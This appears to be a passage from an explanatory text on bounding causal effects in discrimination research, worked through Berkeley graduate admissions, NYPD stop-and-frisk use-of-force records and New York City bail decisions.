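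The shortfall disappeared because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated that 1,433 women would have been admitted if each department had accepted them at its overall rate, while the departments actually admitted 1,493. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a gap shrinks or reverses when the data are split into groups.

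Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees "seem quite fair on the whole". They blamed the campus-wide gap on earlier schooling, which steered women away from mathematics and towards crowded fields. Departments that required more mathematics were easier to get into. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, suggests other possible causes, such as engineering schools that were unwelcoming to women or departments whose advertising put them off. Those would also be failings of the university, but comparing admission rates within departments would miss them.

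Counts for the six largest departments are public. The table uses applicant numbers and admission rates from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, which is based on a statistics textbook.

| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
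| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

The University of Pennsylvania page gives average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, with each department weighted by its total number of applicants. Almost all of the women's advantage comes from department A. Without it, both averages are about 33%.

### Kruskal's objection

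The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor might affect both the department a person applies to and the admission decision. He used the applicant's state of residence as an example, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). Technical skill may be another such factor.

In a hypothetical example, 400 men and 400 women apply to graduate school. Half of each sex are well prepared, but the records don't show which applicants are. All the men apply to one department. The 200 well-prepared women apply there too, while the other 200 women apply elsewhere. If the department admits 80% of well-prepared applicants and 40% of the rest, whatever their sex, it admits 240 of the 400 men (60%) and 160 of the 200 women (80%). Comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that the department favours women.

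Now suppose the department cuts every woman's chance of admission by 20 percentage points. It then admits 120 of the 200 women, or 60%, the same rate as for men. The comparison shows no discrimination, although the department has rejected 40 women it would have admitted if they had been men.

The comparison fails because women applied to this department only if they were well prepared, while men applied regardless. Preparation is therefore related to sex among the applicants, though not among all 800 people. Comparing men and women within a department removes one source of difference between them but introduces another. The distortion can also go the other way and make a neutral department look biased against women.

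Department A's actual rates, 82% for women and 62% for men, are close to those of the neutral department in the example. They could come from a department that favoured women, or from one that treated the sexes alike but attracted better-prepared women. They could even come from a department biased against women, if the women who applied were strong enough.

Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women applying in the same discipline were equally qualified, an assumption they called "clearly false in its most extensive sense". They said it could in theory be tested with examination scores and college grades, but that the practical difficulties were enormous.

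### The range for one department

The causal graph for Kruskal's objection has arrows from sex to department, from sex to admission and from department to admission, plus a hidden common cause of department and admission. The estimand is the controlled direct effect for department A, which is the share of all applicants in the six-department data that department A would admit if they all applied there as women, minus the share it would admit if they all applied there as men.

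Of the 1,835 women, 108 applied to department A, which admitted 89 and rejected 19. The other 1,727 applied elsewhere, and department A might have admitted anywhere from none to all of them. The share of women it would have admitted therefore lies between 89/1,835 and 1,816/1,835, or 0.049 and 0.990. Of the 2,691 men, 825 applied to department A, which admitted 512 and rejected 313. How it would have decided on the other 1,866 is unknown, so the share for men lies between 512/2,691 and 2,378/2,691, or 0.190 and 0.884.

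Because no hidden cause links sex to admission, each sex can stand in for the whole population. The bounds on the direct effect follow by subtraction:

- smallest possible value: 0.049 − 0.884 = −0.84
- largest possible value: 0.990 − 0.190 = +0.80

Cai, Kuroki and colleagues (2008), in *Bounds on Direct Effects in the Presence of Confounded Intermediate Variables*, derived general formulas for these bounds using the linear programming method of Balke and Pearl. For department A, they can be written as follows:

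- lower bound = P(applied to A and got in | woman) + P(applied to A and did not | man) − 1
- upper bound = 1 − P(applied to A and did not | woman) − P(applied to A and got in | man)

The interval is 1.63 wide, out of a logically possible 2. Its width always equals 2 minus both the share of women and the share of men who applied to the department, here 2 − 0.059 − 0.307. The intervals for the other five departments are all at least about 1.56 wide. They would be wider still in the full data, where applicants are spread over 101 departments.

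If no hidden cause affected both department choice and admission, the effect for department A would be the difference in admission rates, 0.82 − 0.62 = +0.20. If we allow a hidden cause of any strength, the records rule out only the most extreme values of the effect.

### Sex as an instrument

Bhadane and colleagues ask whether the data could have arisen if sex had no direct effect on admission in any department. In that case sex would be an instrument for department choice, like the letter in the Michigan voting experiment, since it would affect admission only through that choice. Judea Pearl showed in 1995 that data from any such process must satisfy an inequality. For each department d, it is

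max P(d, admitted | sex) + max P(d, rejected | sex) ≤ 1

where each maximum is the larger of the figures for men and women.

Suppose that 80% of all men apply to a larger, invented department and it admits 90% of them, so 72% of men apply and get in. Suppose also that 70% of all women apply and it rejects 90% of them, so 63% of women apply and are rejected. If sex made no difference to the department's decisions, everyone would be either someone it would admit or someone it would reject if they applied. The men's outcomes would then imply that it would admit at least 72% of people, and the women's that it would reject at least 63%. These shares add up to 135%, which is impossible, so sex must have had a direct effect on admission.

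For department A, men have both the larger share who applied and got in, 512/2,691 = 0.190, and the larger share who applied and did not, 313/2,691 = 0.116. These add up to 0.31, far below 1. Two shares for the same sex can never add up to more than 1, so only the sums that combine one sex's admissions with the other's rejections could exceed it. For department A, those sums are 0.165 and 0.201.

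The formulas for the bounds use the same two sums. The lower bound is 0.165 − 1 and the upper bound is 1 − 0.201. The inequality therefore fails for a department exactly when the range for its direct effect excludes zero. In the invented department, the effect would lie between −0.85 and −0.35.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the inequality on the six-department data. They started with a prior that treated all combinations of sex, department and decision evenly, updated it with the records, and drew a million sets of population proportions from the updated distribution. None violated the inequality, so the probability that the true proportions satisfy it is at least 0.999996. Changing the prior made no difference, and a conventional significance test did not reject the inequality.

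They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data, which is weaker than the 1975 verdict. They prove that when a decision has two outcomes and the attribute two values, any data that satisfy the inequality could have come from a process with no direct effect. The same data could also have come from a process with a direct effect. For department A, any effect between −0.84 and +0.80 fits the data, so satisfying the inequality does not establish that there was no discrimination. A violation would have refuted the claim of no direct effect, as long as the rest of the causal graph was right.

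The data could hardly have failed the test, because the inequality can be violated only if the share of men and the share of women applying to the same department add up to more than 1. The highest total among the six is 0.44, for department C, to which 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied. The data would have passed even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. Every applicant might have been someone who would have applied to a different department had they been of the other sex, in which case no one's treatment as a man and as a woman could be compared directly within the same department. The inequality does not exclude this explanation, although it would be absurd for an admissions office that rejected every woman.

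Bhadane and colleagues also applied the test to 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which gave its cum laude distinction to 6.6% of the men and 3.7% of the women. Unlike the Berkeley gap, this one persisted within academic fields. An analyst who assumed no hidden common cause of field and distinction would conclude that the awards were unfair. Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such a cause and again found the question undecidable. Here too the test had almost no chance of detecting unfairness, because distinctions were so rare that the inequality could fail only if one field contained more than 93% of the students of one sex.

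Even a violation would need careful interpretation, because the graph has no separate variable for differences in preparation that come from how schools treat girls and boys. If women arrive with less mathematics and a department rejects them for that, the effect does not pass through their choice of department, so it counts as direct. A court asking whether the committee had used the applicant's sex would want to separate that from the effect of preparation.

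### What would narrow the range

The simplest additional assumption is monotonicity. If being a woman never helped anyone get into department A, the upper bound falls from +0.80 to 0, but the lower bound stays at −0.84. If being a woman never kept anyone out, the range is 0 to +0.80. The records are compatible with both assumptions, so we cannot use them to choose between the two.

A sensitivity parameter is more useful because it limits how different the people who applied elsewhere could have been. If department A would have admitted them at a rate within 10 percentage points of the rate for applicants of the same sex who did apply, the direct effect of sex on admission there lies between +0.04 and +0.37, in favour of women. The range reaches zero when the limit is raised to slightly more than 12 points.

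That allowance is small. The easier departments tended to require more mathematics, and many of the women who applied elsewhere may have studied little of it. If department A would have admitted only half of those women, but would have admitted the men who applied elsewhere at its actual 62% rate for men, the direct effect would be −0.10. Whether the estimate is in women's favour therefore depends on how department A would have judged the 1,727 women who did not apply to it.

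An analyst can avoid much of that problem by changing the estimand to the effect on the women who applied to department A. The department admitted 89 of these 108 women, and the only unknown is how many it would have admitted had they been men. The average effect on them lies between −0.18 and +0.82. This interval also includes zero, but at most 19 women can have lost a place in department A because of their sex, since it rejected only 19. The limit is much weaker for department F, which rejected 317 of its 341 female applicants.

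Better records would help more than any of these assumptions. If state of residence were the only hidden cause, as in Kruskal's example, a researcher who knew it could compare men and women from the same state within each department and obtain a single value for the effect. Test scores and grades could do the same for preparation, although letters of recommendation and a committee's impression of an applicant would be harder to record.

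An experiment would not require a list of hidden causes. Pearl imagined one in which female applicants keep their choice of department but change the sex on the application form. A department could have two committees judge copies of the same files that differ only in the stated sex. The difference in admission rates would measure the effect of the sex that the committees perceive only if the files contained no other clues, such as first names or the names of women's colleges.

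## Police use of force in New York: records that contain only people who were stopped

The Berkeley records covered everyone who applied, including the people the university rejected. Police records usually leave out the equivalent group, the people officers saw but did not stop. The New York City Police Department's database of about 5 million pedestrian stops, made between 2003 and 2013 under a tactic called stop, question and frisk, is one example. The great majority of the people in it were not white. For each stop, it lists the force officers used, from laying hands on someone to using a baton or pepper spray.

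In a 2019 article, the economist Roland Fryer used this database to compare how often officers used force on stopped civilians of different races, adjusting for recorded differences such as age, sex, precinct and behaviour. He reported racial bias in lesser kinds of force but none in lethal force. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo analysed the same stops in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) and concluded that such comparisons can greatly understate bias or hide it completely.

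Knox and colleagues also found that when Fryer studied a serious level of force, his analysis dropped every stop in which officers had used only lesser force, instead of counting it as a stop below that level. This removed more than a million stops from the analysis of pointing a weapon. When Knox and colleagues put the dropped stops back, the racial gaps generally shrank and most were no longer statistically significant. The problem does not affect the broadest measure, any use of force.

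### Why stopped civilians are hard to compare

Race may affect whether officers stop someone. The four response types from the earlier stop example apply here too: always-stop encounters, never-stop encounters, anti-minority stops and anti-white stops.

Suppose officers have 1,000 encounters with minority civilians and 1,000 with white civilians, in identical circumstances. In each group, 100 encounters involve an assault, and officers stop the civilian in all of them. Another 100 in each group involve jaywalking, for which officers stop only minority civilians. They use force on 40% of the minority civilians and 30% of the white civilians they stop for assault, and on 10% of the jaywalkers they stop.

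The records then show 200 stops of minority civilians, 50 of them with force (25%), and 100 stops of white civilians, 30 of them with force (30%). Officers used force on 50 minority civilians and only 30 white civilians in the same circumstances, but the rate for minority civilians is lower because it includes the jaywalkers, who rarely met force. An analyst who compared the two rates would wrongly conclude that officers treat minority civilians more gently.

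In the causal graph, the stop is a mediator between race and force, and an officer's suspicion or sense of threat is a hidden cause of both the stop and the force. Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley comparison had the same structure. An analyst could control for what the civilian was doing, but the forms do not record an officer's state of mind, and officers have legal reasons to describe a stop in a way that justifies it.

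Better records of stops would not solve the whole problem. Fryer wrote that a regression can recover the effect of race if race is as good as random after adjusting for the recorded variables. Knox and colleagues show that this condition is not enough when officers discriminate in whom they stop. If officers stop a jaywalker whom they would have ignored if white, that person would have faced no force if white, but an analyst cannot learn this from records of stopped white civilians.

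### Four assumptions and a missing number

The estimand is the average effect of race on force among people who were stopped. For each recorded stop, it compares what would happen if the civilian belonged to the minority with what would happen if the civilian were white. If officers would not have stopped the civilian in one of these cases, the outcome counts as no force. Knox and colleagues imagine putting a different person into the same encounter, with the place, time and behaviour unchanged, so the effect leaves out earlier decisions, such as sending more officers to some neighbourhoods.

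The bounds rest on four assumptions. One, mandatory reporting, is that officers record a stop whenever they use force. This is more credible for serious force, which bystanders may film, than for a shove.

Monotonicity again means there are no anti-white stops. It could fail if, for instance, officers suspect white people in a mostly Black neighbourhood of being there to buy drugs.

The severity assumption is that force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in anti-minority stops, for civilians of either race. An officer is presumably at least as likely to use force on someone committing an assault as on a jaywalker.

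The last assumption is that, after adjustment for the recorded variables, officers meet minority and white civilians in the same circumstances. It fails if the analyst does not adjust for neighbourhood and police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily or carry more weapons there. Knox and colleagues call this assumption strong and do not claim that it holds. They point out that every study of this kind makes it, often implicitly. They add that the range of possible effects would otherwise be too wide to be useful.

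The calculation also needs the share of stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white. This share is a half in the invented example. In general, stop records are consistent with any value from 0 to just below 1, so Knox and colleagues treat it as a sensitivity parameter and look for evidence about it elsewhere.

Once the share of stopped minority civilians who would not have been stopped if they were white is fixed, the effect on this group has a single value. In the example, officers used force on 25% of the group. If these civilians had been white, officers would have stopped only half of them and used force on 30% of that half, the rate for white civilians, which is 15% of the whole group. The effect is +10 percentage points.

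Officers used force on 30% of stopped white civilians, all of whom are always-stops under monotonicity. If these civilians had belonged to the minority, they would have met force at the same rate as minority civilians in always-stop encounters. The records contain only the average rate for all stopped minority civilians, which is 25%. By the severity assumption, the rate for minority civilians in always-stops is at least 25%. It is at most 50%, the rate if all 50 uses of force happened in the 100 always-stops. Subtracting the 30% rate for white civilians puts the effect on them between −5 and +20 percentage points.

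Minority civilians make up two thirds of the stops, so the average effect among all the stopped lies between +5 and +13.3 points. The true value in the example is +10. If ρ is the share of discriminatory stops, the general formulas are:

- lower bound = raw gap + ρ × (force rate for stopped white civilians) × (minority share of stops)
- upper bound = lower bound + ρ/(1 − ρ) × (force rate for stopped minority civilians) × (white share of stops)

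The second formula holds when ρ and the force rate for stopped minority civilians sum to at most 1. If ρ is zero, both bounds equal the raw gap, so an analyst who reports the raw gap as the effect among the stopped is assuming that officers never discriminate when they decide whom to stop.

### How many stops were discriminatory

Knox and colleagues based their main figure on a 2007 study by Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss, which compared the number of stops in New York with the previous year's arrests, separately by race, suspected crime and type of precinct. From its estimates, they calculated that 32% of stops of Black civilians were in excess of the number expected if officers had stopped Black and white civilians at the same rate per earlier arrest. The figure for Hispanic civilians was 35%. They consider both estimates conservative, because discrimination may also have inflated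 the earlier arrests of minority civilians.

They checked the figure with an outcome test, which compares how often stops of different groups turn up evidence of a crime. If officers stop Black civilians on weaker grounds, those stops should turn up evidence less often. A 2016 study by Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white civilians and 2.5% of stops of Black civilians.

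With response types, these two hit rates give a lower limit on the share of stops of Black civilians that were discriminatory. Under monotonicity, every stop of a white civilian is an always-stop, so the hit rate for always-stops is 3.8%. If always-stops of Black civilians have the same hit rate, the overall rate of 2.5% for Black civilians is a weighted average of 3.8% for always-stops and some lower rate for discriminatory stops. If discriminatory stops never turned up anything, they would make up (3.8 − 2.5)/3.8, or 34%, of all stops of Black civilians. If their hit rate were 1.9%, the share would be 68%. The outcome test therefore gives a minimum of 34%, close to the 32% from arrests.

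The main objection to the test is that it uses average hit rates, while an officer's standard for stopping someone shows in the least suspicious people the officer stops. The hit rate also includes people who were obviously carrying something. Suppose officers stop anyone with at least a 2% chance of having a weapon, whatever their race. Half of the white civilians they stop have a 2% chance and half have a 6% chance, for a hit rate of 4%. Half of the Black civilians they stop have a 2% chance and half have a 3% chance, for a hit rate of 2.5%. Race played no part in any stop, but at least 37.5% of the stops of Black civilians would count as discriminatory under the calculation above.

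The error can also go the other way. Suppose officers stopped Black civilians who had at least a 1% chance of a hit, and equal numbers of those they stopped had chances of 1%, 2% and 9%. The hit rate would be 4%, the same as for white civilians. The test would show no difference, although a third of the stops of Black civilians fell below the standard that officers applied to white civilians.

Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Defenders of the test reply that there is no good reason to expect stopped white civilians to be guilty more often unless officers hold them to a different standard. Goel, Rao and Shroff also adjusted for many things that officers could see before a stop, which makes the two groups more alike. Knox and colleagues accept that the test depends on equal hit rates in always-stop encounters, and their own bounds need a similar assumption about circumstances.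 They note that the test is uninformative about discrimination if officers also make anti-white stops.

### The results and two corrections

Using these shares, Knox and colleagues found much larger effects than those in the raw comparisons. The table gives their figures for extra uses of force per 1,000 stops of Hispanic civilians compared with white civilians, after adjusting for recorded characteristics. Each row includes more serious force.

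| Level of force | Raw gap | Bounds on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use of hands | 15.4 | 78.9 to 88.3 |
| Pushing to a wall | 2.4 | 22.2 to 25.8 |
| Handcuffs | 0.4 | 13.0 to 15.3 |
| Drawing a weapon | −0.1 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| Pointing a weapon | −0.3 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The raw gaps in the last two rows are slightly negative, which would suggest that officers were a little less likely to draw or point a weapon at Hispanic civilians because of their ethnicity. But by the formula for the lower bound, the effect on drawing a weapon is positive if the share of discriminatory stops is above about 1.5%, and the effect on pointing one is positive if the share is above about 9%. Someone who doubts the 35% figure could therefore still accept that both effects are positive, provided the other assumptions hold.

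Officers used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in the period. The raw comparison implies that about 75,000 of these cases, or 10%, would not have happened if the civilian had been white. Knox and colleagues put the number at about 307,000, or 39%.

They later corrected the article twice. The *Erratum* (2020) corrected one sentence about Hispanic civilians pushed to a wall. The table was correct, but the sentence gave the effect as at least 26 per 1,000, eleven times the raw gap, instead of at least 22, nine times the raw gap.

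In 2026, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reported a coding error. The software had used 35% as the share of discriminatory stops for both Black and Hispanic civilians, but the share for Black civilians should have been 32%. This made the bounds for Black civilians slightly too high. For example, the table put the lower bound for handcuffing at 16.6 per 1,000, but a 32% share gives about 15.5, the number already in the article's text. The researchers say the error does not change any substantive conclusion, and the small size of the adjustment supports that.

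### Which assumption matters most

In June 2026, Cooper and colleagues, who include Knox and Mummolo, analyzed the data with the autobounds software, dropping assumptions one at a time. They considered only whether officers used any force, comparing Black with white civilians without adjusting for recorded characteristics, and fixed the share of discriminatory stops at 32%.

| Assumptions | Effect among the stopped |
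|---|---|
| All four | 0.106 to 0.121 |
| Without severity | 0.074 to 0.121 |
| Without monotonicity | −0.237 to 0.207 |
| At most 5% of stops of white civilians are anti-white | 0.020 to 0.207 |

The published figures imply that officers used force in roughly 22% of stops of Black civilians and 16% of stops of white civilians, and white civilians accounted for about 14% of the stops. These percentages are enough to reconstruct the first two rows.

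If the stopped Black civilians had been white, officers would not have stopped 32% of them and would have used force on 16% of the rest, or 11% of the total. The effect of race on this group is therefore about 11 percentage points. If the stopped white civilians had been Black, officers would have used force on between 22% and 33% of them, so the effect on this group is between about 6 and 17 points. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the stops gives an overall effect of 10.6 to 12.1 points.

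Without the severity assumption, all the force on Black civilians could have happened in discriminatory stops and none in always-stop encounters. The stopped white civilians would then have met no force if they had been Black, an effect of −16 points. They are such a small part of the records that the lower end falls only to 0.074, so the effect is still positive. Few people would believe this scenario, because officers would have to use force on about 70% of the Black civilians they stopped only because of race, and on none in situations such as an armed robbery. The upper end does not move, because the population that produces it already satisfies the severity assumption.

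Monotonicity matters far more. Without it, some stops of white civilians may be anti-white stops. The 16% force rate among stopped white civilians would then be an average over anti-white and always-stop encounters, and would no longer measure how often officers use force against white civilians in always-stop encounters.

The stop records would look the same at either end of the bounds. At the upper end, officers use force on white civilians only in anti-white stops and never in always-stop encounters, so none of the stopped Black civilians would have met force if they had been white. At the lower end, officers rarely use force in anti-white stops but often use it on white civilians in always-stop encounters, so many of the stopped Black civilians would have been worse off if they had been white.

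If at most 5% of the stops are anti-white, nearly all the stopped white civilians are always-stops again, so their force rate is a fair guide to how officers treat white civilians in those encounters. The lower bound that Cooper and colleagues report rises to 0.020, just above zero. The upper bound stays at 0.207, although one would expect it to fall too, because officers used force in 16% of the stops and the 5% that may be anti-white cannot include all of those.

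Whether the effect is positive therefore depends on how common anti-white stops are. Knox and colleagues thought they were rare or nonexistent. In 2020 they repeated their analysis without stops for suspected drug deals, the most obvious place to look for anti-white stops, and the results hardly changed. That check does not cover other reasons for stopping a white person who looks out of place, and the number of anti-white stops cannot be determined from the stop records alone.

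The sign of the effect depends much less on the 32% than its size does. If the share of discriminatory stops were zero and the four assumptions held, the effect would equal the raw gap of about 0.06, and a larger share would make it larger. Rejecting both the outcome test and the comparison with arrests is therefore a reason to doubt the size of the effect, but not its direction.

Cooper and colleagues treat the stops as independent, and their confidence intervals extend only about 0.001 beyond the bounds on each side. The 2020 article allowed for similarities among stops in the same precinct. For the same comparison, its bounds were 0.113 to 0.125 and its confidence interval was 0.085 to 0.152.

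### When stop records might be enough

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that selection is less of an obstacle if researchers ask a narrower question. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the police report on an arrested person and decides whether to press charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it came before the prosecutor learned the person's race. A researcher can therefore look only at people who were arrested and ask what the prosecutor would have done if the report had given a different race.

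Gaebler and colleagues call the condition for answering this question from arrest records subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would treat the case if the file described the person as Black, and likewise if it described the person as white. This fails if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher does not have, and such statements are more common in cases with white suspects. Gaebler and colleagues applied the approach to about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county. They also suggest that it could work when one person makes both decisions. For example, an officer might pull over a driver after glimpsing the driver's skin tone, then form a new impression from the name on the licence.

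In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied to an early draft, arguing that race would be unrelated to potential force among stopped civilians only by coincidence. Stops of minority civilians mix always-stops with anti-minority stops, while stops of white civilians mix always-stops with any anti-white stops. The condition requires both mixtures to have exactly the same average potential force. If there are no anti-white stops, officers would have to be as violent in anti-minority stops, such as those for jaywalking, as in always-stops, such as those for assault. Assigning civilians to encounters at random would not guarantee this, because the mixtures form afterwards, when officers decide whom to stop. If the circumstances of the encounters also differ by race, the bias from those differences would have to cancel the bias from selection exactly.

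Gaebler and colleagues objected to the original article's claim that its assumptions were necessary. Knox and colleagues conceded that the word "necessary" could mislead out of context, since an analyst can always identify an effect by making some other assumption, but they maintained that the alternatives were not credible for police stops.

The coincidence argument no longer applies when the records are complete. If a researcher has everything the prosecutor read, two files that differ only in race differ in nothing else that could affect the charge, however the police chose whom to arrest. Complete records are a realistic hope when a decision is made from a written file. They are much less realistic for police force, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, perhaps within seconds, based on impressions that nobody writes down.

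The narrower question also leaves out part of what many people would call discrimination. In the invented example, suppose officers would use force on 10% of white jaywalkers if they had to stop them. Race then has no effect on force once a jaywalking stop has begun, so the 10 minority jaywalkers on whom officers used force contribute nothing to the effect, even though officers would not have stopped them or used force on them if they had been white. Knox and colleagues also object that this estimand depends on what officers would do in stops they would never make.

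### The stopped or everyone officers meet

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, question Knox and colleagues' choice of estimand. They show that the average effect among people who were stopped can be negative even when officers are, on average, both more likely to stop minority civilians and more likely to use force on those they stop.

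In an invented city, officers have 10,000 encounters with minority civilians and 90,000 with white civilians, in the same mix of circumstances. In 50 of every 1,000 encounters, officers would stop a civilian of either race (always-stops). In another 60 they would stop only a minority civilian, and in another 40 only a white one. Among the people they stop, they use force on 22% of minority civilians and 20% of white civilians.

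Officers then stop 11% of minority civilians and 9% of white civilians. Across all encounters, they use force on 2.4% of minority civilians and 1.8% of white civilians, so being a minority civilian raises the risk of force.

Among the stopped, the effect has the opposite sign. Officers used force on 242 of the 1,100 minority civilians they stopped, and would have used it on 100 of them if those civilians had been white. They used force on 1,620 of the 8,100 white civilians they stopped, and would have used it on only 990 if those civilians had been minorities, because they would not have made the anti-white stops. In total, officers would have used force on 488 fewer of the stopped civilians if all of them had been minorities than if all had been white. Averaged over the 9,200 stops, the effect is −5 percentage points.

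The records omit the 5,400 white civilians whom officers did not stop but would have stopped if they had belonged to the minority. The reversal in this example requires anti-white stops, which monotonicity rules out. A reader who doubts monotonicity has reason to doubt both the sign of the effect among the stopped and its usefulness as a summary of how police treat people.

Zhao and colleagues propose the causal risk ratio instead, which is the risk of force in an encounter if the civilian belongs to the minority, divided by the risk if the civilian is white. For each race, the risk is the chance of a stop times the chance of force in a stop. The overall stop rate cancels out of the ratio, leaving

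risk ratio = (ratio of force rates among the stopped) × (minority-to-white ratio among stops) / (minority-to-white ratio among encounters)

If minority civilians make up 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, for example, the formula multiplies the raw ratio of force rates by 4/(1/3), or 12. It assumes mandatory reporting and similar circumstances for both races, but it doesn't need monotonicity or the severity assumption. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the New York data that the raw comparison may understate the effect of race on the risk of force by a factor of 10 or more.

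In the 2026 reanalysis, the raw ratio is about 1.4, and officers stopped about six Black civilians for each white one. If they encountered equal numbers of each, the risk ratio would be about 8. It would fall to 1 only if Black civilians made up about 89% of the Black and white civilians whom officers encountered. This calculation ignores differences between neighbourhoods, which could matter a great deal.

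However, nobody counted the encounters, so Zhao and colleagues used a survey of New York metropolitan area residents and a national survey about contact with the police. The first includes a much larger area than the city, and the second covers stops rather than encounters. Knox and colleagues distrust population figures here because police often stop people who live elsewhere. The risk ratio therefore replaces an assumption about anti-white stops with one about whom officers encounter, which researchers could at least measure.

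The problem is worse when the records contain only people against whom police used force. Such data, like those in the retracted article by Johnson and colleagues on fatal shootings, are consistent with any effect of race from −1 to 1. Suppose police killed 50 minority and 50 white civilians. If they had encountered only those 50 minority civilians and a million white ones, the effect of being a minority civilian on the risk of death would be almost 1. If they had encountered a million minority civilians and only those 50 white ones, it would be almost −1. Data on the racial mix of everyone police encountered would have made it possible to estimate a risk ratio by comparing that mix with the racial mix of the dead.

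Knox and colleagues propose collecting such data with highway cameras. Researchers could photograph a random sample of passing cars, use the number plates to find out which ones police stopped and what happened next, and record much of what an officer could see, including the car's speed and condition. They could then estimate the effect of race over all encounters as a single number, as long as the recorded details capture the relevant differences between drivers. They could still estimate only a range for the effect among drivers who were stopped. Shootings are so rare that such a study might not observe any.

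## Bail decisions in New York City: misconduct is seen only for released defendants

Court records of bail hearings list everyone who came before a judge, including the people the judge detained. Judges are supposed to detain people who would otherwise miss court or commit a crime, but nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released.

In New York City, a judge decides on bail at a hearing soon after the arrest, usually taking a few minutes. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studied 595,186 such decisions made by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants before trial. Comparing only cases from the same courtroom and shift reduces the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

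Part of that gap could reflect differences in risk. Among released defendants, 33.2% of Black defendants and 26.6% of white defendants committed pretrial misconduct, meaning they missed a court date or were arrested for a new crime. Arnold and colleagues therefore asked whether judges release white and Black defendants at different rates when both would behave the same way if released.

### Equal treatment of equally risky people

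Every defendant has a potential outcome under release, which is 1 if the person would commit misconduct if released and 0 if not. A group's risk is the share of its members whose potential outcome is 1. The estimand is a weighted average of two gaps in release rates between white and Black defendants, one among those who would commit misconduct and one among those who would not. Each gap is weighted by that kind of defendant's share of all defendants. A positive value means that judges treat Black defendants worse on average.

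This estimand differs from the effect of changing a defendant's race. Suppose a judge never learns anyone's race and releases exactly the defendants with no earlier arrest. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants without an earlier arrest would commit misconduct if released, as would 60% of those with one. Half of the Black defendants have an earlier arrest, but only a quarter of the white defendants do. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the judge releases 67% of Black defendants and 86% of white defendants. The estimand is large and positive, even though changing the race on a file would not change the judge's decisions.

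Arnold and colleagues count the gap as discrimination because they want to measure disparate impact, whatever its source. Some people would say that this judge does not discriminate, since the rule is the same for everyone and earlier arrests do predict misconduct. The measure treats defendants as equally qualified if they would have the same misconduct outcome when released, which makes it a case of the "total discrimination" of Bohren, Hull and Imas. Arnold and colleagues think a plaintiff would probably need to show such a gap to win a disparate impact case, but that it might not be enough. A court could also ask whether another rule would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. A disparate treatment case generally requires evidence of intent as well.

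The measure also takes defendants' risk as given. If heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods makes a new arrest more likely, it raises the measured risk of Black defendants, and the measure does not treat that increase as discrimination by the judge.

### A range for a group's risk

Suppose a judge releases 90% of a group's defendants, and 25% of those released, or 22.5% of the whole group, commit misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the 10% who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released, so the group's risk is between 22.5% and 32.5%. If the judge releases only 70%, and 25% of those released commit misconduct, the range is 17.5% to 47.5%. The width of the range always equals the share of defendants the judge detains.

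If courts assign cases to judges effectively at random, all judges see groups of defendants with the same risk, apart from sampling error. The risk must therefore lie in every judge's range. The stricter judge's decisions alone are consistent with a risk of 47.5%, but the lenient judge's decisions rule out anything above 32.5%.

Data from a strict judge can also narrow the range. Suppose a third judge releases 70% of defendants and 40% of those released commit misconduct, which gives a range of 28% to 58%. Combining the three judges' ranges puts the risk between 28% and 32.5%. The third judge must be releasing some people whom the lenient judge detains, so the judges disagree about who is dangerous. Many studies of randomly assigned judges assume that they all rank defendants in the same order. The bounds do not need that assumption, which statistical tests reject for the New York judges.

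If the judges' ranges did not overlap, either the judges saw different kinds of defendants or they affected misconduct in some way other than by deciding whom to release.

### From risk to discrimination

A value for a group's risk is enough to calculate the release rates in the estimand. In New York, 23.1% of all Black defendants were released and committed misconduct, and another 46.4% were released and did not. If the risk of Black defendants was 40%, judges released 58% (23.1/40) of those who would commit misconduct and 77% (46.4/60) of those who would not. If the risk was 50%, they released 46% and 93%, respectively.

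Each pair of risks, one for white and one for Black defendants, gives one value for discrimination, so a computer can search all the possible pairs for the smallest and largest values. The overall release and misconduct rates are consistent with a risk of 20.4% to 43.7% for white defendants and 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) reports that bounds of this kind put discrimination between −1 and 10 percentage points, so it could be negative or positive.

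The table also includes the bounds that Arnold and colleagues obtained by estimating the misconduct rates of lenient judges, those who release 80%, 85% or 90% of each group.

| Judges used | Risk, white defendants | Risk, Black defendants | Discrimination, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, combined | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% | −1 to 10 |
| Those releasing 80% | 22.1% to 42.1% | 28.0% to 48.0% | 2.1 to 9.2 |
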